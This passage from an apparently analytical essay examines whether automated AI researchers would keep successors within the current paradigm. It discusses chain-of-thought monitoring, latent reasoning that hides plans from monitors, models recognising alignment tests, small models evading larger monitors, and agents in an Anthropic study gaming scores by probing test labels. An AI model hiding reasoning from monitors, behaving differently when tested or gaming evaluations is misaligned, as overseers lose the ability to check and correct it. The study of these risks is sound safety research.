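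METR's first estimate, for models released from 2019 to early 2025, was that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If *H* is the horizon now and *d* the doubling time in months, the horizon after *t* months is *H* · 2^(*t*/*d*). A year from now, that gives

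- 27 × 2^(12/3.6), or about 270 hours, at the recent rate
- 27 × 2^(12/7), or about 90 hours, at the older one.

A developer who assumed the older rate would prepare to oversee agents that can do a little over two weeks of full-time work on their own. At the recent rate, the agents could do nearly seven weeks of work. After two years, the forecast from the recent rate would be more than nine times the forecast from the older one.

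People who track these numbers professionally have also been wrong about them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher revised an earlier forecast and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours on METR's usual kind of software task by the end of 2026. The 27-hour figure comes from newer and harder tasks, so it doesn't show whether that guess was too high.

This matters for safety because evaluators base risk judgements on such trends. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used a deliberately aggressive six-month extrapolation and concluded that further development would pose low risk if trends held. It could not rule out a break in the trend from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute. Conservative researchers might make such breakthroughs rarer, but they would not prevent a large increase in compute.

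An earlier speedup in AI progress also happened within the current paradigm. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models, which developers still train with the current recipe.

### Faster along the same road

Automated researchers may themselves be changing the pace. METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast compares them with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The evidence is hard for outsiders to weigh. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. They saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop a further acceleration,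 as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises their conclusions. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors.)

The blogger nostalgebraist, in a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers another explanation for the faster improvement in Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement rose once, by about the same factor. Anthropic may simply have reached large-scale reinforcement learning later, and AI assistance may have contributed little to the speedup.

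The two readings lead to different forecasts, though neither requires a new kind of AI system. A late, one-off gain would leave Anthropic on a steeper but still straight trend line, while a gain from AI assistance could grow as the assistants improve.

Conservative research may be especially well suited to speeding up AI progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han combined published model recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for large models, and that many changes to model design were valuable because they made large training runs possible. But they also cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt,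 who has noted that automated researchers could find many of these data improvements by training on different datasets and comparing the results. An agent could do this thousands of times without having any radical ideas.

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, considers how much such work could add. He imagines a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, of whom 800 look for gains within the current paradigm and 200 investigate new paradigms. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, human researchers make a laboratory about four times as efficient with its compute each year. Ball suggests that automated researchers might raise this to 4.8 times, 8 times or, in an extreme case, 40 times. They might also just find the same improvements sooner and then run out.

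Ball thinks that faster progress within the familiar paradigm might matter less than many in the industry believe, and the scaling law gives some support for this. An efficiency gain works like extra compute, so with *α* at 0.05, a fourfold gain cuts the reducible loss by 6.7% in a year, an eightfold gain by 9.9% and a 40-fold gain by 16.8%. Going from a fourfold to a 40-fold yearly gain therefore makes the loss fall only about two and a half times as fast. This also suggests that much of OpenAI's sevenfold change is due to how slow its pretraining had been before.

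But a small change in loss can come with a large change in what models do. At 0.156 a year, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, and that was enough for what Mowshowitz calls a huge leap, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Chan and colleagues point out that people and institutions may not speed up along with AI research. If a laboratory needs four months to understand each new model but trains a new one every three, it falls further behind with each generation, even if the design is familiar.

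### Which tools would survive a new design

Chan and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A faster pace widens the gap because people have more experiments and decisions to check. A familiar design could narrow it by keeping existing oversight tools useful.

How much a familiar design helps depends on what each tool needs. Some tools need a system that writes out its reasoning, some need only a trained network, and some work on any program that takes actions on a computer. The table covers a successor built outside the current paradigm, for example one trained without broad pretraining.

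| Tool | What it needs from the successor | After a change of design |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Readable reasoning that the system depends on for hard tasks | Stops working if the system no longer writes its reasoning out |
| Interpretability | Internal activity that researchers can split into meaningful parts | The general approach may work, but some methods may not |
| Behavioural tests | Inputs to vary and outputs to check | The tests still run, but their results may mean something different |
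| Honesty training | A training stage that can reward truthful answers to questions | Plausibly works, with little evidence either way |
| Monitoring by trusted models | Actions that the monitoring model can follow | Still works on actions, but may lose the reasoning text |

A new design could weaken chain-of-thought monitoring more than any other oversight method. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning exposed many cases of cheating and helped to show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) reported that models are bad at shaping their reasoning on request. A model that can't control what it writes in its reasoning is less able to hide a plan there.

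Korbak and colleagues warned that this opportunity may be fragile, and it has begun to weaken without any change of paradigm. In an experiment on four reasoning models, reported in METR's *Notes*, a small amount of fine-tuning raised the models' control over their reasoning from 2.9% to 8.8% on average, on tasks unlike those used in training. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this kind of control, while lower pretraining loss and some architectural changes improve models' ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. They call both measures imperfect proxies, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

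A familiar design can become harder to monitor as it improves, which complicates the case for conservatism. Developers can forecast a successor's strength because its loss falls along a known curve, but as the loss falls, the model has less need to write its reasoning down. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiles evidence that this link is consistent and asks all leading laboratories to publish it for their own models. An automated researcher that keeps whatever lowers the loss would therefore make chain-of-thought monitoring less effective, even if it used only familiar methods. The laboratory could slow this decline by adding a monitorability test to the score, in line with Korbak and colleagues' advice to consider how development decisions affect monitoring.

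Interpretability depends less on a system's exact design. One widely used method trains a second network to split a model's internal activity into many components, with only a few active on any one piece of text. Researchers then look at which texts activate a component to work out what it represents. This could carry over to other kinds of AI, because any general system needs only a little of its knowledge for a given task. Different systems that learn about the same world may also form similar internal representations, though this is still a hypothesis. If they do, researchers might be able to translate a new system's components into those of a language model they already know. There is less reason to expect this of other methods such as steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity.

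Even when the design is familiar, researchers usually have to train the second network again for each new model. Their experience of which methods give misleading answers does carry over.

**Behavioural tests** would run almost unchanged on a completely different system, because a developer could put the same temptation in front of it and record what it does. The results would be harder to interpret. A questionnaire that reliably identifies language models that flatter their users might predict nothing about a system that learned in some other way. With a familiar design, developers have a record of how earlier models scored and how they later behaved, so they can judge how far to trust a good score. This record may be the most valuable thing that conservatism preserves, because nobody can quickly rebuild it for a new kind of system.

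Even so, the record is becoming less reliable. In another of the METR notes, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the environment looks fake or the task looks like a trap. If a model can recognise an alignment test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and past scores are less useful for interpreting new ones.

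**Honesty training** can include asking a model, at the end of a task, whether it cut corners, and rewarding it for a truthful confession. Developers could do this with any system that can answer questions and be trained on its answers, even one that isn't a transformer or didn't begin by predicting text. But they can reward truthfulness only where they can check the truth, and they have to hope that the habit extends to cases they can't check. A different kind of system might generalise differently from its training. With present models, developers have at least some experience of when honesty extends to new cases.

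In **monitoring by trusted models**, an AI system that developers have good reason to trust watches one they trust less. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, developers typically have one leading agent review both the actions and the written reasoning of another. A trusted language model could still review the actions of a successor with a new design, and developers could still block any dangerous actions.

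METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes experiments in which the relative strength of the agent and the monitor also affected how often the monitor caught problems, though an earlier METR study found that small models could learn to evade larger monitors. Faster progress makes monitoring less effective even if the design never changes. Suppose developers need a year to decide that a model is trustworthy enough to monitor others. If time horizons double every seven months, the newest agents will by then have a time horizon about three times as long as the monitor's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, it will be ten times as long.

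Conservatism deserves credit only for preserving what a new design would remove. Behavioural tests and action monitoring would mostly still work on a new design, so the main benefits of keeping a familiar one are readable reasoning, which is already weakening, and the experience that helps people interpret the other tools' results. That experience is a real advantage, but the total benefit is smaller than it would be if a new design made all these tools unusable.

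### When partial understanding is too little

A critic could accept all of this and still object that people don't understand present systems well enough to be reassured when a new one resembles them. People know how to run the training process but know much less about what it produces. Pachocki's own writing gives this objection some support. The first section of *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) is headed "Intellect we don't fully understand", and his *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes pretraining as less interpretable than the methods that draw on it.

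The AI Security Institute writes that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, and cites recent incidents, including one during its own testing. Several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are also weakening. Both problems concern the most familiar AI designs.

One reply is that the tools would be worse for a new design. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a single failure could do. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of harmful actions by a familiar system and 50% of those by an unfamiliar one, that its misses are independent, and that developers withdraw a system as soon as they catch it. The familiar system has a 0.8% chance of completing three harmful actions unnoticed, compared with 12.5% for the unfamiliar one. The familiar design is therefore much safer if harm builds up over many small actions. But if the first harmful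 action could be catastrophic, the chance of missing it is 20% for the familiar system and 50% for the unfamiliar one, and both are too high to accept.

Partial understanding is also more useful if people have time to improve it before the next system arrives. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a definite milestone. One milestone might be developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. A familiar design could help here too, because such limits need a measure that applies to every laboratory's models, and a system that didn't predict text would have no log-perplexity to compare.

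The comparison is difficult even among present models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If the first splits the passage into 125 tokens and the second into 160, their losses per token are 0.80 and about 0.63. Measuring loss per character of a shared text would remove this particular distortion.

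A limit on loss would also leave laboratories other ways to improve their models. According to Lorica, Anthropic's response is that laboratories would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, and automated researchers could help with both.

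## How successors could leave the paradigm anyway

Experience with today's AI systems will lose much of its value for oversight if the next systems are unlike them. Cautious automated researchers make that less likely but don't rule it out. People can come up with an unfamiliar idea themselves or tell agents to look for one. Small changes can also add up to a system unlike today's, and even one small change can remove something that monitoring depends on.

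### A person has the idea

*Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, revisits an old scenario in which a small team takes an AI system from "unimpressive" to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power. Byrnes expects a person to discover the next AI paradigm, with language models as a helpful research tool.

If he is right, the conservatism of agents' own proposals hardly matters, because here they only have to carry out someone else's. An agent that would never suggest giving up gradient descent can still write and debug the code for a person who does. Suppose one unorthodox idea in 500 works, and a small team can test ten a year by hand. The team will wait 50 years on average for a success. If agents do enough of the coding for the team to test 100 ideas a year, the average wait falls to five years. Agents save less time if each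 test needs a lot of computing power, because they can't make it cheap.

In a more hopeful view of this scenario, people would by then have powerful and relatively harmless language models to help make the new system safe. Byrnes doubts that they would use the models that way. He points out that many capable people could already be working on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, but perhaps 1,000 times as much money and effort goes into making those agents more powerful. The ratio is a guess, and a laboratory could change its priorities, but his point is a fair reason not to assume that cheap research labour will go to safety by default.

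Investors are already paying people to look for new paradigms. Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, founded Core Automation in 2026. The company was seeking up to $500 million in August, according to Axios (2026). The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes plans for learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and for architectures that scale better than transformers. Tworek wants small teams and capable agents to do work that used to take whole organisations, starting with the company's own research.

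Another start-up, Flapping Airplanes, has raised $180 million to build systems that need far less training data. It estimates that current models use 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much data to learn as humans do. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports that closing this gap could mean replacing gradient descent.

Replacing broad pretraining or gradient descent would mean leaving the current paradigm. Both replacements are still only aims, and most attempts to replace a method that works this well will probably fail. But neither company can hope to beat the largest laboratories by doing the same thing with less money, so both have a reason to keep trying.

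### Agents told to look beyond the transformer

Core Automation's plan depends on what agents can do when someone directs them away from familiar designs. Meta has tried this with two systems, AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design, described in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The stated aim was for agents to design foundation models "beyond standard Transformers".

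AIRA-Compose gave 11 agents 24 hours to combine basic computational building blocks into very small models. The researchers then built larger versions of the best designs, with up to 3 billion parameters. The search produced 14 architectures, some of them rearranged transformers and the rest hybrids of transformer parts and Mamba, an existing alternative that keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each word with all the earlier ones. At 1 billion parameters, the best rearranged transformer was 2.4% more accurate than Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, and the best hybrid was 3.8% more accurate. So the agents improved on a standard transformer, but mostly with parts people had already invented.

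AIRA-Design gave twenty agents a more demanding task, writing new attention mechanisms for long texts. Their designs came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human results on two tasks. The agents also wrote training scripts, and one that used Claude Opus 4.5 with greedy search beat the best published score for a fixed amount of training time. The agents did better against human results when tuning a known process than when inventing a mechanism, which is what you'd expect from conservative researchers, though two tasks are not much evidence.

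The earlier ASI-Arch project shows more clearly where such designs come from. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention avoids this by using a fixed-size memory. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, had agents run 1,773 experiments to improve on DeltaNet, a linear-attention model designed by people. They tested about 150 of the resulting designs at a larger size, and 105 beat the existing ones.

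The best design scored an average of 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet across 14 tests, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, the strongest human-designed competitor. Xu and colleagues trained five finalists at full size, and these designs beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on tests that the search had used and 0.29 on new ones. They conclude from the gain on the new tests that the search had not simply fitted its designs to the old ones. The gain may have been smaller on the new tests because they are harder to improve on, since Mamba2 scored 0.71 points higher than DeltaNet on the old tests and 0.13 lower on the new ones. One finalist was only 0.07 points ahead of DeltaNet overall.

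Xu and colleagues also asked a language model to classify the source of each idea in the designs.

| Source of the idea | All 1,773 designs | Best 105 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| The system's own earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| The model itself | 10.1% | 6.6% |

The best designs relied less on the model's own ideas than the others. They mostly sent information along several parallel paths and used learned controls called gates to control how much of each path to keep. Gates and convolutions are old techniques. Agents sometimes proposed mechanisms borrowed from physics, but these were rare among the best designs. Xu and colleagues think this reliance on known ideas is exactly what one would want in such a specialised field.

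The system encouraged novelty. It rejected proposals that were too similar to earlier ones, and a language model's rating, based partly on novelty, made up a third of each design's score. But other rules worked against radical designs. The system stopped any run that trained at less than half the usual speed, and a new method that nobody has optimised could easily be that slow. It also discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the answers were leaking into the model's input. That assumption is sensible because such leaks are much more common than breakthroughs, but the rule would also have discarded a real breakthrough.

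Human researchers in this field are also cautious. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that published designs mainly differ in what the memory stores, how the model revises it and how the model reads it, and that each design changes only one or two of these.

None of these designs left the current paradigm, since the researchers still pretrained every model by gradient descent. A real departure would have to come from changes to training data or training algorithms, and *ASI-Evolve* (2026) applies a similar search to both. The architecture searches also show that agents can design competitive alternatives to the transformer if a laboratory asks for them. In ASI-Arch, the number of successful designs rose almost in proportion to the number of experiments, so a laboratory with more computing power could find many more.

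### One layer at a time

A laboratory could also move away from the transformer without ever deciding to. Each layer of a transformer reads a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. If *x* is the list and *f* is what the layer computes, the next layer receives

*x* + *f*(*x*)

Engineers can replace *f* with almost anything that takes in and returns a list of the same length. This makes it easy to swap layers in and out of a working model.

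Suppose a model has 48 layers and its developers replace four of the original layers in each generation. Every new model shares 44 layers, or 92% of its design, with the one before. After 12 generations, none of the original layers remain. Meta's hybrids of transformer and Mamba parts would fit in the middle of such a series. ASI-Arch also built on its own results this way. About 78% of its successful designs from after the 900th experiment descended directly from one of the first 900.

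The training recipe can also change gradually. A laboratory might use a tenth of its training compute for reinforcement learning, then half, then nine-tenths, while always pretraining on broad data first. The steps would stay the same, but knowing what a network learns from human text would explain less and less of the model's behaviour.

Drift is hard to notice because developers compare a new model with its predecessor, and the two look alike. They could catch more of it by also comparing the new model with one from several generations back, and by checking from scratch that their oversight tools still work. The risk is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how quickly those tools lose accuracy under this kind of drift.

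### Looping the same layers

A tiny change on Scott Alexander's family tree of AI methods can still matter a great deal for safety. The clearest example is latent reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in its internal numbers instead of in words.

As *Reflections on Neuralese* explains, an ordinary transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through its layers. It then converts the last list into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process starts again from the bottom layer.

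Later steps can reuse numbers from earlier ones, but those numbers only move upward through the layers. To bring a finished result back to the bottom and continue working on it, the model has to write something down. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning in a transformer must pass through the written text, though people may not understand that text.

In a simplified model where each layer performs one step of reasoning, a calculation with *S* steps in a row needs at least *S*/*L* written tokens, where *L* is the number of layers. With 100 layers, a 10,000-step calculation needs at least 100 tokens. There are two main ways to reduce that number:

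- **Looping.** A looped transformer, also known as a model with recurrent depth, passes its numbers through the same layers more than once before it writes a token. If it goes through all 100 layers twice, the minimum falls to 50 tokens.
- **Feeding numbers back.** Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta (2024) built a system called Coconut, which takes the final list of numbers and uses it directly as the next input, without turning it into a word. With 99 such silent rounds before each token, the same calculation could fit behind a single token.

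Both changes could improve performance, because each word carries little information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A list of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Most of those bits won't hold anything useful, but a model still loses a lot of information when it has to pick one word. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* adds that written reasoning uses computation on words like "the" and "is" that do little to solve the problem. Coconut beat ordinary written reasoning on logic tasks, partly because it could keep several possible solutions open at once.

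But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning then has less text to check. If a model can complete a plan to deceive its users in the steps it doesn't write out, the plan may never appear in the text. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) describes the same trade-off, in which latent reasoning takes less compute but is harder to monitor.

Laboratories may still find it hard to switch. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists six reasons to expect a move to latent reasoning, which some researchers call neuralese, and seven to doubt it. One of the seven is that reasoning in natural language may already work so well that finding anything better would take a lot of extra training.

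OpenAI may have taken a step in this direction. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's Astra model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. An anonymous source identified the technique as recurrent depth, according to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

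Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and did not deny that the model used recurrence. Hashim takes this to mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. The simplified model supports that reading for long problems. If the number of silent steps rises from 100 to 200, a 10,000-step calculation still needs 50 tokens. But a 150-step calculation, which used to require some written reasoning, can now be done silently. The change matters most for short pieces of reasoning, and nobody knows how many steps a harmful plan would need.

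Models were already getting better at working without written reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff found that the length of task models can complete without it has doubled roughly every year. METR's overall time horizon has recently doubled every 3.6 months. The two figures come from different tasks, but they suggest that models still rely on written reasoning for the longest work. A monitor that reads this reasoning can therefore still catch a lot, unless greater depth makes models improve faster at working without it.

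Outsiders could judge this better if laboratories published more about their designs. In *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, the AI safety group Redwood Research asks companies to report regularly, with outside verification, how much latent reasoning their architectures allow. It suggests measuring *opaque serial depth*, a proxy for how many consecutive reasoning steps a model can perform without putting any into words. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki himself co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers report this to the AI Office.

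Conservatism gives little protection against this kind of change. Looping reuses layers that engineers already understand and leaves the training recipe alone, so a cautious researcher might propose it. OpenAI's staff credited people with the ideas they discussed behind Astra, so there is no sign that an automated researcher was responsible, but one could easily come up with similar ideas.

### If scaling keeps working

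Laboratories have less reason to look for a new paradigm if they can reach their goals with the current one. AI researchers disagree about whether they can. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of these researchers in August and September 2025. A later summary, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), reports that 12 of the 21 who gave a clear answer expected scaling trends to continue until AI could match the work of human AI researchers. Others thought reaching that point would require a breakthrough in something like memory, creativity or research taste.

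Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles. But one professor described automating research as a "humongous search" over the choices that affect a model, and saw no obstacles. A PhD student argued that current language models could not produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance. Two interviewees said of automated research in general that generating ideas is fairly easy for AI, but picking out the good ones is hard.

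The split between companies and universities is hard to interpret. Company researchers see new systems first, but people who believe in the technology are also more likely to join a company, and companies have reasons to exaggerate. The sample wasn't random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. Field and colleagues also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The interviews took place before AI systems began proving major conjectures in 2026, so some of the sceptics may have since changed their minds about creativity.

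Alexander argues that even a needed breakthrough might not take long. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In a simple version of the rule, the chance that a new paradigm arrives within *t* years is

*t* / (*a* + *t*)

where *a* is the age of the current one. The transformer is nine years old, so this gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For something as important as deep learning, which is 16 years old, the 25% point is a little over five years away. These match Alexander's estimates, and he thinks progress will be faster because the field has many more researchers than before and will soon have AI ones as well. Still, the rule uses nothing except the paradigm's age, and anyone who counts the reasoning models of 2024 as a new paradigm will get a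 much earlier date.

Alexander also expects laboratories to avoid the risk of a new paradigm as long as scaling works. In the past, new paradigms became useful when the previous one stopped turning extra resources into better results, and language models haven't reached that point. His argument seems right for a complete change of recipe, which could waste an expensive training run. It is less convincing for small changes of architecture, because OpenAI made one while its scaling was going well, if the report about Astra is correct.

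Today's architectures suit a world with plenty of computing power and relatively few researchers. A laboratory with a million AI agents could build more complicated designs, with many specialised parts that no human team would have the patience to tune. The AI safety researcher Alex Mallen has raised the possibility that today's architectures will remain the best choice even then. One possible reason is that agents would still need computing power to test their designs, so a simple design that uses it well would keep its advantage. Nobody has tested whether this would happen.

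If scaling stalls, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try out the proposals they already have. Automated researchers could add many more, even if most of their proposals are unoriginal. The laboratories would already own enough chips to train a promising new design at full scale. They could then replace a familiar system within months, but would have no record of how earlier models of the new kind had behaved in tests or in use.

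## What automated alignment researchers have achieved with familiar methods

If the next AI systems stay within the current paradigm, known alignment methods may do much to align them, and cautious researchers could be good at applying those methods. Anthropic published two studies in 2026 that gave AI agents alignment problems with a measurable score. In both, the agents did better than human researchers, mostly by combining known techniques, though the humans had far fewer attempts.

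### A weak teacher and a strong student

The earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is the scalable oversight experiment that Clark described. It uses a small stand-in for supervising a more capable system, in which a weak language model takes the place of the human supervisor and labels examples for a stronger one. The automated researcher has to find a way to train the strong model on these labels, some of which are wrong, so that it does as well as if it had learned from correct ones.

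The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

where *w* is the accuracy of the weak teacher, *c* is the accuracy of the strong model when it learns from correct labels, and *s* is its accuracy when it has only the teacher. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a correctly trained student 80%, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75.

On the main task, picking the better of two chatbot replies, two team members spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23 at best. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing results and code, and scored 0.97. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

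The agents had an advantage in this comparison. They had several times as many working hours as two people have in a week, and they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. But the best method also worked on tasks the agents had not been tuning for. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that it scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, the latter still twice the human baseline. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code.

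Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right, corrects the doubtful ones, trains the student and repeats. It scored 0.78 in the small experiment but improved the production model by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The method relies on the student having useful preferences before training, and on production data those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences badly. They tried only one method, so the result is weak evidence about the agents' other methods, but it fits their observation that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

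Most of the ideas were simple and intuitive, though several succeeded in directions the team had expected to fail. The team called one idea "alien". It keeps only the training examples whose labels fit how the strong model groups similar texts. Even this idea combined standard statistical tools, nearest-neighbour comparisons and logistic regression, in an unusual way.

The agents were more inventive at getting around the rules. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Agents also found that they could learn the correct label for a test question by changing only that answer, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rose. The team had not predicted these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but agents that do conventional research can evidently still pursue a score in unconventional ways.

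### Nine starting points

The April agents did better when each started with a different research direction. Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine a vague one, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of different training examples. A second team of nine got no directions and soon settled on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions. This team made much less progress, though it still scored almost three times the human baseline.

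More detailed guidance didn't help. When the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the ideas relied heavily on the same few approaches, and many that sounded principled failed in practice. Agents also did worse when they followed a fixed sequence of research steps than when they chose their own, because the fixed sequence pushed them into full training runs before they had tested an idea in smaller experiments. These findings come from development runs that the team did not repeat at full scale.

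Development runs also suggested a way to fix one weakness of the keep-or-discard loop. A search guided only by scores may drop a whole line of research because one training run became unstable. An agent that reads the training logs can find the fault, correct the settings and repeat the run.

### Ten failures to fix

The August study had agents work on ten known kinds of misbehaviour. Its first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later narrowed the title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which better describes a study limited to failures that already have tests.

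For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that showed the problem and had plenty of room to improve. Four AI "librarians" first surveyed the research literature. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same steps:

- The agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, searches the web and picks a method.
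- It writes a short paper describing the method and the reasons for it, before it has any results.
- A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects methods that use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a second monitor checks that the paper matches the code.
- The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
- A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see.

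The agents tried 44 methods for reward hacking and 151 to 221 for each of the other failures. The table shows what share of the gap the best method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
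| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
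| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% |

### How the score works

Each failure has three to five tests. For each test, the share of the gap closed is

*c* = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is perfect. One hallucination test had a baseline of 0.577, so a method that raised it to 0.80 would close 0.223 / 0.423, or about 53% of the gap. The overall score for *n* tests is the geometric mean:

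(*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The best sycophancy method closed 67.7% of the gap on a test of whether the model gives honest feedback and 33.3% on a test that uses people's accounts of personal disputes. Its overall score was 26.4%, so the third test must have been at about 8.2%:

(0.677 × 0.333 × 0.082)^(1/3) ≈ 0.264

An ordinary average would have been 36.4%, but the geometric mean is lower because it penalises uneven progress. A perfect result on the feedback test would raise the overall score only to about 30%, while doubling the weakest result, from 8.2% to 16.4%, would raise it to about 33%. A method that brings no improvement on just one of the tests scores zero overall.

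Chen and colleagues found that agents need several tests to work on. In one experiment, a team had only one prompt-injection test to work on. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test but only 2.0% on a second, and it did worse than the untrained model on a third.

The main study also included tests that the agents never saw. On a hidden benchmark for each failure, the top leaderboard method beat the untrained model in all ten cases. Chen and colleagues then tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held up. They also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation.

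Along with these gains, the models got worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the ability check because its samples were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. The first version of the paper described the models' general abilities as preserved, and the current version says "largely" preserved.

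### The same method, many times

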